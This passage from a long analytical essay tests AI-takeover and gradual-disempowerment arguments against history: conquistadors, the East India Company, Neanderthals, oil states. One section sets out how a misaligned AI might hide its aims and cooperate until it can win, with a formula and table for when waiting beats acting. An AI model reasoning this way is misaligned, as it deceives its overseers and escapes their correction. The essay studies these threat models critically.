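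Rulers have also checked the officials who controlled their papers. In the 1690s the Kangxi emperor of the Qing dynasty, which had replaced the Ming, began asking selected officials to write to him secretly. Their letters bypassed the grand secretaries, and he answered them in his own hand. His son extended the system to more than a thousand officials, so he could compare several accounts of the same event. Niu proposes something similar for AI. Systems should keep a record of the documents they left out, and important recommendations should come with a written case against them. Someone would still have to read these records and objections. Kangxi's son worked through dozens of secret letters on a busy day, but later emperors left more and more of the drafting to a new council.

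## Peoples and species displaced by a stronger rival

Slave soldiers and chancellors took power from inside the states they served. Other rulers lost power to outsiders who landed with a few hundred men, and many species disappeared after people reached their habitats.

### Kokotajlo's three conquistadors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three small forces that took control of large societies or trade routes within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, was one of the largest cities in the world. Cortés entered it that November and, by his own account, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. In the summer of 1520 the city's people rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses.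 The Spaniards returned with a huge native army and captured the city in August 1521.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men, just as a civil war was ending. He arranged to meet the victor, Atahualpa, in Cajamarca, then captured him in an ambush and massacred his guards. He ruled through Atahualpa for some months, killed him, and in November 1533 occupied the capital, Cuzco. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than him.

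Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if it is divided by infighting, knows little about the place, and has only somewhat better technology and political skill than its opponents. An AI system might therefore take over without "god-like" technology. It might win with better drone software and better propaganda, or advise one human faction against another and end up ruling the winners. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as mostly diplomatic. The conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next fight, so he never has to be stronger than everyone else combined.

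The Indian Ocean case is weaker than Kokotajlo's essay suggests. Albuquerque's attack on Aden failed in 1513, though Kokotajlo writes that he had completed his plan to control the region's trade by then. The Portuguese never closed the Red Sea, and by mid-century large quantities of spices were again reaching Egypt by that route.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to fit. He says he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and then found Albuquerque. But searching for a third success doesn't show how many attempts failed. Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) quotes the historian Matthew Restall's view that failed Spanish expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Early campaigns in Yucatán failed, and so did Pedro de Alvarado's attempt to take the northern part of the Inca empire in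 1534 and 1535. Kokotajlo would reply, correctly, that most of these expeditions never attacked an empire and that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell. But two cases are few, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow.

### Disease, allies and old quarrels

In comments on an online copy of AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Matthew Barnett argued that disease accounted for most of the conquistadors' success. He cited estimates that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population, and said that a civilization that loses 90% of its people has more or less ceased to exist. Kokotajlo answered that the Spaniards would then have beaten an opponent a thousand times their size instead of ten thousand times, which he still considered remarkable. They disagreed about whether a state that loses 90% of its people loses 90% of its power or nearly all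 of it. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests happen in "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three histories.

The 90% figure for Mexico doesn't belong in this argument, because it describes the decline in some regions over a whole century. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) concludes that the epidemic of 1520 killed between a tenth and a half of the people in central Mexico, perhaps near the middle of that range. Over the century, the population fell by more than half, and later epidemics, forced labor and heavy tribute all contributed. *O debate inesgotável* (Waizbort, 2019) likewise argues that disease alone can't explain the collapse.

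Smallpox came too late to explain how Cortés got into Tenochtitlan. It reached the coast in April or May 1520 and the capital that autumn, after the Aztecs had expelled him. It then helped him a great deal by killing many warriors, as well as Cuitlahuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out and who died after reigning for 80 days. It also killed rulers friendly to Cortés, who wrote that their people asked him to appoint successors.

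Researchers disagree about which disease killed the emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived in Peru. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) describes the accepted history, in which he died of smallpox and his sons then fought over the throne. A report by the InterAmerican Institute suggests that he may instead have died of bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes. If so, Europeans played no part in starting the civil war that helped Pizarro.

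Historians now give much more weight to local allies. Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers in the final siege. Kokotajlo gives figures of about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The war was therefore decided between two native armies of roughly similar size. After the defenders won a battle in late June 1521 and sacrificed 68 captured Spaniards, tens of thousands of attackers went home, then came back in July when the city was close to falling.

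The allies had good reasons to join. The city-state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Mexican empires usually taxed the cities they defeated but left local politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect the Spaniards to try to rule directly. Tlaxcala did keep some self-government for the rest of the century, which was more than most of its neighbors got.

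Restall's explanation combines disease, native disunity and steel swords, and he thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend puts more weight on technology, including ships, horses and printing as well as weapons. Both explanations are compatible with Kokotajlo's claim that a modest advantage can be enough, but they make the conquests look more like a civil war that outsiders joined and eventually won than the work of a tiny force.

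The Aztecs' best chance to avoid conquest came in July 1520, when Cortés's beaten army took shelter in Tlaxcala and the Aztecs were trying to rally the other native states against him. McCaa recounts how one Tlaxcalan ruler, Maxixcatzin, persuaded his people to stay loyal to Cortés. If they had abandoned him, his expedition would probably have been destroyed.

The Aztec rulers lost control in August 1521, but the Spaniards didn't yet have it. Tlaxcala and another city-state, Tetzcoco, were better placed than the Spaniards to dominate the region, and the Spaniards and their allies campaigned in and around the old empire for another 26 years. In Peru, the Inca royal family held out in the mountains until 1572. *The Conquest of the Incas* therefore describes a conquest that took "forty years, not one".

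### The East India Company

Britain's conquest of India also depended on local allies, and it began with a defeat. In 1686 the East India Company, a London trading corporation, went to war over the terms of trade in Bengal with the Mughal empire, which ruled most of India. The Company sent warships and a few hundred soldiers, but Mughal forces drove it from its main post in Bengal and besieged it in Bombay. In 1690 its envoys begged the emperor Aurangzeb for a pardon and paid a fine of 150,000 rupees. He could have expelled the Company for good, but he let it return because its trade was profitable and the war had shown it was weak.

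By 1757 the Company had better-trained infantry, but the Mughal side had changed more. After Aurangzeb died in 1707, provincial governors began to rule for themselves. The governor, or nawab, of Bengal captured the Company's base at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive retook it and joined a plot by local bankers and commanders to replace the nawab. At Plassey, in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. Much of the larger army never fought, because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, was in the plot. The Company then made him nawab.

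Mir Jafar still ran the courts and collected the taxes, but he owed the Company an enormous sum and relied on its troops. In 1760 the Company replaced him with Mir Qasim, who proved less compliant. Mir Qasim moved his capital farther from Calcutta, trained a European-style army and went to war with the Company in 1763. He lost, allied with the Mughal emperor and the ruler of neighboring Awadh, and lost again at Buxar in 1764. The next year the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and this revenue could pay for a much larger army.

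| Date | Formal control of Bengal | Effective control | Could local rulers have reversed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1690 | Mughal emperor | Mughal governors | They had not lost control |
| 1757 | Emperor and nawab | Divided between nawab and Company | Probably, until 1764 |
| 1765 | Emperor and nawab, with the Company as tax collector | Company | Only with help from other Indian states |
| 1858 | British crown | British government | Very unlikely after the defeat of the 1857 rebellion |

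Help from other states was possible for some time. The southern state of Mysore forced the East India Company to make peace in 1769. The Marathas, a confederacy in western and central India, made a British army surrender in 1779, and Mysore destroyed another in 1780. The two were then fighting the Company as allies, but the Marathas made a separate peace in 1782. The Company defeated Mysore in 1799, broke the Marathas' power by 1818 and annexed the Punjab in 1849. For India as a whole, the point of no return probably came between 1782 and 1818, decades after it had passed in Bengal.

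In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year the British government took over the Company's territories. Ministers in London had supervised the Company's policy since 1784, so the takeover gave the crown formal control of a government it already largely directed.

### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, and the first modern humans to arrive there did not displace them. Modern humans had reached what is now Israel by about 180,000 years ago, yet Neanderthals were living there more than 100,000 years later. In 2022 a team led by Ludovic Slimak reported a modern child's tooth, about 54,000 years old, from Grotte Mandrin, a cave in southern France. If the identification is right, modern humans used the cave for perhaps a few decades before Neanderthals returned and lived there for thousands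 of years.

The lasting expansion came later. Bones from Ranis, in Germany, show that modern humans were there by about 47,500 years ago. In 2014 Tom Higham and colleagues used improved radiocarbon methods to date the end of the Neanderthals in Europe to between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, which means the two groups shared the continent for roughly 6,500 to 8,500 years. Igor Djakovic and colleagues estimated an overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years in France and northern Spain. The overlap in a single valley may have been far shorter, but dates this old have errors of several hundred years, so researchers can't distinguish an overlap of one generation from one of ten.

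Axel Timmermann's computer simulations reproduced the extinction of the Neanderthals realistically only when modern humans were the better competitors. Some researchers blame the climate for the extinction. Stalagmites from Romania record severe cold spells around 44,000 and 40,500 years ago, close to when Neanderthals disappeared from several regions, but they had survived many earlier ones.

Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed in 2017 that modern humans may not have needed any advantage to replace the Neanderthals. In their model, small bands die out at random and neighboring bands of either species take their place. Modern human bands keep arriving from Africa, but no Neanderthals arrive from elsewhere. The Neanderthals eventually disappear even if both species are equally likely to win each replacement, because only modern humans can be replenished from outside. Their disappearance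 is therefore weak evidence that modern humans were much more capable, though the model doesn't prove that the species were equal.

Neanderthals did not vanish completely either. They had children with modern humans, mostly between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago, and most people whose ancestry is from outside Africa get 1% to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

### Large mammals

About two-thirds of the world's genera of large mammals (over 44 kilograms) died out between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Australia and the Americas lost the most, and Africa lost the fewest, perhaps because its animals had evolved alongside human hunters.

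Footprints in New Mexico show that people were in North America at least 21,000 years ago, and most of the continent's mammoths, horses and giant ground sloths had gone by about 12,000 years ago, so people and these animals overlapped for about 9,000 years. The overlap is only about 1,000 years if counted from the spread of the Clovis people, whose stone spear points are sometimes found with mammoth bones, across the continent about 13,000 years ago. In Australia, people arrived at least 50,000 and perhaps 65,000 years ago, and most of the giant marsupials were gone by about 40,000 years ago.

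In North America the ice age was ending at the same time, so the effects of hunting are hard to separate from those of climate. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues found that the numbers of large animals followed temperature more closely than they followed human population. But the team estimated both populations from counts of radiocarbon dates, a method that is as uncertain here as it is for early European farmers.

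Islands provide a better test of whether people or climate caused the extinctions. Ground sloths on Cuba and Hispaniola survived the end of the ice age and lasted thousands of years longer than those on the mainland, disappearing only after people arrived. This is good evidence that warming alone did not kill the mainland sloths. Mammoths on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, survived until about 4,000 years ago, but there is no sign that people reached the island before the mammoths died out. Most researchers now think people played a large part in the extinctions, and the argument is mainly about how much the climate contributed.

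Hunters could have wiped out a species without noticing. Suppose a population of 10,000 mammoths would grow by 3% a year without hunting, and hunters kill 4% a year. The population shrinks by about 1% a year and falls below ten after nearly 700 years, which would look like an instant in the fossil record. But a hunter who watched the herds for 30 years would see them shrink by only about a quarter, and could easily mistake that for bad luck.

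Extinction was faster where the animals had nowhere to go. The moa, large flightless birds of New Zealand, died out within about 150 years of the first Polynesian settlements.

### One place or the whole

In each of these cases, the newcomers could take one place quickly but needed far longer to take the whole region.

| Case | One place | The whole |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico and the Maya region | Tenochtitlan: under 2 years | To the fall of the last Maya kingdom in 1697: 178 years |
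| Inca empire | Cajamarca to Cuzco: 1 year | About 40 years |
| India | Bengal: 8 years | To the annexation of the Punjab: 92 years |
| Neanderthals | France and northern Spain: 1,400 to 2,900 years | Europe: 6,500 to 8,500 years |
| Large mammals | North America: about 1,000 to 9,000 years | Worldwide: about 40,000 years |

Much of the difference in how long displacement takes comes from how many places the newcomers can enter at once. If they need 50 years to take over each valley and enter one at a time, 100 valleys take 5,000 years. With the same 50 years per valley, the total falls to 500 years if they can enter ten at a time, and to 50 if they can enter all of them together. For most of history, the number of places they could enter at once depended on ships, horses and the number of people willing to go.

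When a series of conquests takes a long time, the peoples conquered later benefit from the delay only if they learn from the earlier conquests. There is no sign that Atahualpa had heard of the fall of Tenochtitlan 11 years earlier, while Kokotajlo thinks Pizarro copied Cortés's methods. Indian rulers were much better informed. Mysore and the Marathas saw what had happened in Bengal, hired European officers and trained modern infantry. They won several battles, but they also fought each other, and some of the Marathas' neighbors preferred the East India Company to the Marathas.

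By July 1520, it may already have been too late for the Aztecs to keep Spain out of Mexico, even though they could still have defeated Cortés. If Tlaxcala had turned him away that month, Tenochtitlan would probably have survived that war. But smallpox was already spreading inland, and the Spanish colonies in the Caribbean were full of men who had heard about the gold.

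## How arguments about AI use this history

Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to argue that an AI system could take over with only a modest advantage. Most other arguments about losing control to AI also depend on some claim about the past, often a single untested sentence. Laying out each argument as premises and a conclusion makes that claim easier to check.

### Serving people because they are useful

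The argument for gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues runs roughly as follows.

1. *(From history)* States and markets have served ordinary people because they needed their labor, taxes and consent.
2. AI will remove most of that need.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them, because competition punishes those that keep people involved.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make each other worse, so people can't use one to repair the others.
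5. Therefore people will gradually and permanently lose influence, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Kulveit supports the historical premise by citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects because they needed money and soldiers for war. The British crown's dependence on Parliament fits this well. But rulers and employers have often needed people and still treated them terribly. The Black Death made labor scarce across much of Europe in the 14th century. In England, wages rose and serfdom faded over the next century and a half. In Prussia, Poland and later Russia, lords tied peasants to the land and demanded more unpaid work. These lords needed their peasants as much as the English lords did, but peasants in the east found it harder to leave or resist.

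A more accurate premise would be that the powerful serve people who can withhold something the powerful need. This makes the argument more worrying in one way, because people could lose their bargaining power to AI before they lose their jobs. An employer that could replace any striker with an AI system within a day would have little reason to negotiate, even if most of its staff were still human.

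Some people who contribute little to the economy live well, such as pensioners in rich countries. They have votes, savings and younger relatives, and the law protects their property. According to a reply posted on Kulveit's behalf, a worker who loses his savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments or state payments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and no workers would be left to defend the arrangement.

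### Evidence from oil states

States funded by oil come closest to testing the historical premise, because their rulers can pay for a government without taxing citizens much. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will make powerful people neglect everyone else, as it says resource-rich states neglect their citizens today. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to do so. The paper states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty".

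The claim that oil states neglect their citizens is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens pay no income tax and get free schooling and health care. The United Nations reported in 2010 that Oman had improved its human development, a measure of health, education and income, more than any other country since 1970. Venezuela did become desperately poor after 2013, but it was also an oil state during the four decades of elected government that began in 1958. Equatorial Guinea is a better example of neglect. Oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa per head, yet most of its people stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979.

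Citizens of the Gulf monarchies mostly lack political influence. In Kuwait, rulers once depended on money from merchants, who in 1938 forced the ruler to accept an elected assembly. He dissolved it within months. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that after oil exports began in 1946, the ruling family no longer needed the merchants' money, and the merchants largely gave up their political role in return for a share of the new wealth. This is good evidence for the premise, because it compares the same country before and after its rulers stopped needing the money. But Kuwait also got an elected parliament in 1963, well into the oil era. The emir suspended it in 2024.

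Researchers who have compared many countries disagree about whether oil wealth weakens democracy. In 2001, Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that becoming dependent on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harmful effect appears only from about the late 1970s, after many governments had taken over their oil industries and kept more of the income.

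Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. This suggests strong institutions can survive a new source of income, though Norway also kept taxing its citizens' work. Gulf rulers still have reasons to keep their citizens content. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in new benefits, apparently because he feared a revolt. Oil seems to make it easier for rulers to deny people power, at least where people had little to begin with, but it doesn't reliably lead rulers to let them go hungry.

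If fear of revolt matters this much, automating armies and police may be more dangerous than automating office work. The point of no return would then depend more on whether rulers still needed human soldiers to stay in power than on how many people still had jobs.

### Many small harms and one shock

In Kasirzadeh's account, a long decline and an abrupt end are parts of the same catastrophe.

1. AI will cause many smaller harms that spread and worsen each other.
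2. *(From history)* Accumulated harm makes a society less resilient, until a shock it could once have survived brings it down.
3. The modern world is so interconnected that the collapse would be global and irreversible.
4. Therefore smaller harms from AI could end in an existential catastrophe, without any superintelligent system.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake evidence and constant surveillance have destroyed people's trust in institutions and in each other. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, governments are too distrustful and too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

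The historical premise has some support, since states face rising risk in their first two centuries and slow recoveries preceded most of the Pueblo collapses. But the scenario illustrates the premise poorly. Blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it's hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed.

After Rome, the Maya kingdoms and the Bronze Age palaces fell, people went on farming and eventually built new states, which is evidence against the claim that a collapse caused by AI would be irreversible. Kasirzadeh anticipates this objection and replies that no past civilization was as interconnected as ours, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but the world economy grew by about 6% in 2021 after shrinking by about 3% in 2020. A collapse that destroyed power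 grids would also shut down most AI systems, which might give the survivors a chance to rebuild without them.

Kasirzadeh wants different safeguards for sudden and gradual catastrophes. Central control of the most advanced AI would guard against a sudden takeover. Many separate bodies would watch particular sectors for accumulating damage and share what they found.

### Waiting until it can win

The case for an abrupt takeover relies more on incentives than on history.

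1. A capable AI system has aims that conflict with people's.
2. If it acts on them too early, people will stop it and change or replace it.
3. It understands this and can hide its aims.
4. Its chance of success grows as it becomes more capable and people give it more to do.
5. Therefore it will cooperate until it can win, and people will see little sign of trouble beforehand.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson writes in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that by the time the risk of a takeover is apparent, it may be too late to respond. He adds that AI systems might pretend to be aligned while sabotaging the research meant to align them. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes in detail how this could happen. In one of its two endings, AI systems make people rich and gradually take over the economy and much of the military, then kill nearly everyone with biological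 weapons in 2030.

Waiting has a cost, because people might discover or replace the system first. Suppose there is a chance *d* of this each year, and an attempt would succeed with probability *p* now and *p*′ next year. If the system cares only about taking over, it does better to wait whenever

(1 − *d*)*p*′ > *p*

The table gives an invented example in which the chance of success rises to 70% in year 6.

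| Year | Chance of success if it acts now | If it waits a year and *d* is 10% | If it waits a year and *d* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 11% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 59% | 33% |
| 5 | 65% | 63% | 35% |

With a 10% yearly risk of removal, the system waits until year 5 to act, and its overall chance of taking over is about 43%. With a 50% risk, it acts in year 3, when an attempt would probably fail, and its overall chance is only 7.5%. Replacing systems often would therefore greatly reduce the chance of a takeover, unless each new system shared the old one's aims and continued its efforts. A system that got something it valued from cooperating might never attempt a takeover.

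Some people have waited like this. Sima Yi, a general in the Chinese state of Wei, pretended to be senile so that his rival, the regent Cao Shuang, would stop worrying about him. Sima Yi seized the capital when Cao Shuang left it with the emperor in 249 CE, and his grandson took the throne in 266. Mir Jafar also hid his plans until his troops stood aside at Plassey.

Other cases don't fit. Egypt's mamluks killed Turanshah when he threatened to replace them, and there is no sign that they had planned a coup for years. Britain's ministers gained power without any secret plan. The East India Company attacked the Mughals far too early. This gave Aurangzeb the kind of clear warning that developers might hope to get from a failed AI takeover, but he let the Company back in for the sake of its trade.

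Even when a plot was secret, people could often see the dependence that made it possible. Sima Yi was well known in Wei as an experienced general with many supporters, and al-Salih had relied increasingly on his mamluks for years. In *AI 2027*, people can likewise see that AI systems run their factories and weapons, but not what the systems intend. An overseer who can't tell whether an AI system has hostile aims can still measure how much damage it could do if it did.

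A sudden advantage could also make a long wait unnecessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as badly outmatched as the Aztecs were by Cortés. Cortés is a misleading precedent for overwhelming force, since he lost his first fight for Tenochtitlan and needed a huge native army to win the second. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect rival countries to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, in which case the struggle would start before anyone had an overwhelming advantage.

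### Whether everyone could lose power

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are really about misaligned AI or about power concentrated in a few hands.

1. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners keep control of what the systems run.
2. Those owners are people.
3. If AI systems don't do what their owners want, the underlying problem is misalignment.
4. Therefore either misaligned AI causes the loss of control, or some people keep power while the rest lose it.

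Davidson says that wages may disappear but income from capital will still go to its owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax the wages. Most people might lose influence, but the few dozen people who lead the main countries and AI companies would not. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree to stop. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

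Kulveit's answer distinguishes formal from effective control. He doubts that a few dozen people really control large states and companies even now, because the person in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. A government's AI systems could be loyal to the state as a whole, and officials might then only approve what the systems had already decided. Loyalty to one person, such as a president, would instead turn a republic into a dictatorship, a change that both the state and its citizens would resist.

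He also argues that owning capital won't be enough, because property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Davidson replies that property rights already depend on the state. Beren Millidge gives other reasons in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. The most valuable assets in a new economy may be ones that nobody owns yet, much as factories became more valuable than farmland. Investors can't easily buy a share of every new company, and the fastest-growing ones may not need their money. One commenter answers that AI could change this, arguing that the aristocrats would have kept their position if they had owned most of the capital and most industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer.

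Davidson expects people to keep their influence over culture as long as they have the money to choose what they read and watch. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want to buy. For example, the French court before the Revolution read Voltaire even though his ideas were bad for it. But witty writers were scarce, and if AI makes engaging writing cheap, people who want to keep power could easily commission writing that serves their interests.

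The historical record supports Kulveit's point that ownership and titles don't guarantee power. The British crown, the Tang emperors and the nawabs of Bengal all had formal control but little real power. But in each case the power went to other people, as Davidson would predict. History has no example of everyone losing power, so the argument that AI could cause this has to be based on what is different about AI.

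This history gives less support to Davidson's hope that a few leaders could coordinate. Mysore and the Marathas both knew what the East India Company had done to Bengal, yet their alliance against it fell apart. Davidson himself says coordination could fail because each country, fearing spying, might refuse to let the other's AI inspect its systems, so neither could verify that the other was keeping its promises. One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that leaders might knowingly accept AI taking over in a century if they could be rich and powerful until then.

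Davidson also thinks that work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because once it begins people will understand the problem better and could put millions of AI researchers to work on it. This is reasonable if the decline is visible and leaves people enough power to act. But the English landowners could see their decline for decades, and this mostly helped individuals move their money. It did not save the landowners' position as a class.

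### Resistance and sudden turns

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse.

1. *(From history)* When technology threatens people's livelihoods, they organize and fight back.
2. *(From history)* Such conflicts are hard to predict and can change how a technology develops.
3. The gradual accounts largely leave out this resistance.
4. Therefore a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

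He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farmworkers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. He expects AI to divide people into "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on it, and opponents who have lost jobs or autonomy. Countries may also take different paths. The European Union, for instance, might cushion job losses better than the United States.

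Fear of AI could transform society before the most advanced systems exist, a change Jedlička calls a "social singularity". People might react so strongly to the prediction of superintelligence that they prevent it from being built.

Historians and social scientists have good reason to think that revolts are hard to predict. The economist Timur Kuran pointed out that people who oppose a government often hide it until others speak up. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that the size of a riot can then depend on one person. If one person in a crowd of 100 will riot alone, another will join if one person is rioting, a third if two are, and so on, all 100 will riot. But if the person who needed one other rioter instead needs two, only the first person riots, though the crowd is almost the same.

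The evidence that resistance works is mixed. The British government made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and industrialization continued. The Swing Riots may have achieved more. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. After a five-month strike in 2023, which Jedlička cites as an early sign of resistance, Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI.

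But the writers won because studios still needed them, which also supports Kulveit and colleagues' starting premise. Strikes will be less effective if AI can do the strikers' work, as will revolts if soldiers can no longer refuse to shoot. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to hold off a revolution. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, but fewer people have a reason to join it then.

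Jedlička's criticism is also a little too strong when applied to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries during the decline. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before a sudden revolt. Unlike a takeover, this abrupt change might return control to people, but it could also fail and leave them with less control than before. He also doesn't rule out an attempted takeover by AI, which could happen whatever the public thinks.

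### Whether a peaceful decline would be bad

Matthew Barnett, who argued with Kokotajlo about the conquistadors, thinks that losing power gradually and peacefully could be a good outcome.

1. *(From history)* The aristocracy lost relative power during industrialization, but most people gained, and individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse.
2. People could likewise get richer by trading with AI systems, with the law protecting their property.
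3. AI systems may themselves deserve moral consideration.
4. Therefore a peaceful decline in humanity's relative power need not be bad.

In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complains that "disempowerment" can cover a future in which people earn less than 1% of the world's income but live very well. He objects to AI systems taking power by force, but has far fewer objections if they gain it through legal rights and voluntary trade. He compares AI systems to children, whom we expect to grow up and pursue their own goals.

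Davidson also thinks that not handing decisions to AI might be a grave mistake, but only if the AI is aligned and would make better decisions on people's behalf. Barnett's view covers AI systems with goals of their own.

The aristocracy is a less comforting example than Barnett suggests. Britain's nobles lost power fairly peacefully, but many French and Russian nobles lost their land or their lives. The British nobles also lost power to other people, who ate the same food, lived under the same laws and sometimes married into their families. Ordinary people could clearly enjoy what they gained from industrialization, but nobody knows whether AI systems could enjoy their gains.

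Relative power could matter even to people who are getting richer. Suppose people own 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems own 1%, and that people's wealth grows by 10% a year while the AI systems' grows by 15%. People would still own about 91% after 50 years, but 54% after 100 years and only about 1% after 200. Their wealth would grow nearly 14,000-fold in the first century, but the amount of land can't grow like that. If AI systems were buying land for data centers and power plants, people with 1% of the wealth might be able to afford only about 1% of the land. Food could then become expensive without anyone breaking the law.

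Barnett expects so much abundance that providing for everyone would be easy, and points out that the law already protects individuals from a society far stronger than they are. Critics reply that chimpanzees could never have made a law that kept humans out of their forests. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people would probably not survive for long once AI systems controlled the future, even if each system started out aligned with its user.

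People routinely delegate decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that this becomes dangerous when they permanently lose the means to change the rules or take authority back. British aristocrats kept some of those means. After the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, its members could still delay bills and serve as ministers, and their sons could stand for the House of Commons. People who had handed everything over to AI might live more comfortably than any aristocrat did, but they could later change the terms only if the AI systems agreed.

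## Whether any of these cases is a fair comparison for AI

Kokotajlo compares AI systems to conquistadors, Duvenaud compares humanity to the English kings, and Barnett compares it to an aristocracy that fell behind as industry grew. Each comparison suggests a different speed for the loss of control, and nobody has shown that any of them is right. Philosophers have known since the 19th century that choosing the right comparison is difficult.

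### One event, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true. An Englishman with tuberculosis would then have a 10% chance of benefiting if we class him with the English and a 90% chance if we class him with people who have tuberculosis.

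The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later suggested using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. A doctor would look for records of Englishmen with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira. But the narrowest class for AI might be machines that can do most human work and operate worldwide. That class has no past members, so forecasters have to choose among wider classes, none of which is a narrower version of another.

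| AI treated as | Past cases | How long it took | Who ended up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new rival species | Moa; Neanderthals in France and northern Spain | About 150 years; 1,400 to 2,900 years | The newcomers |
| A servant class | Egypt's mamluks; British ministers | Weeks; about 150 years | The servants |
| A conqueror | The Inca empire; India | 1 to 8 years for the first center, 40 to 92 for the whole | The conquerors |
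| A competing firm | Nokia's smartphones; US Steel | 5 years; up to 83 years | Rival firms |
| An ordinary technology | Electric power in American factories | About 40 years | The technology's owners |

The times vary almost as much within some classes as between them. Someone who decides that AI is most like a servant class still has to choose between a few weeks and a century and a half. Averaging doesn't help either, because the average of Nokia's 5 years and US Steel's 83 is 44, which is far from both.

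The last row of the table reflects the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and object to treating AI as something like a separate species. Electricity spread slowly. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the economist Paul David found that electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899, and a little over half by 1919. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before the motors were of much use. They also never lost control to the motors, so anyone who puts AI in this class is assuming that people will keep control of it, as well as that it will spread slowly.

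### Comparing cases or studying the mechanism

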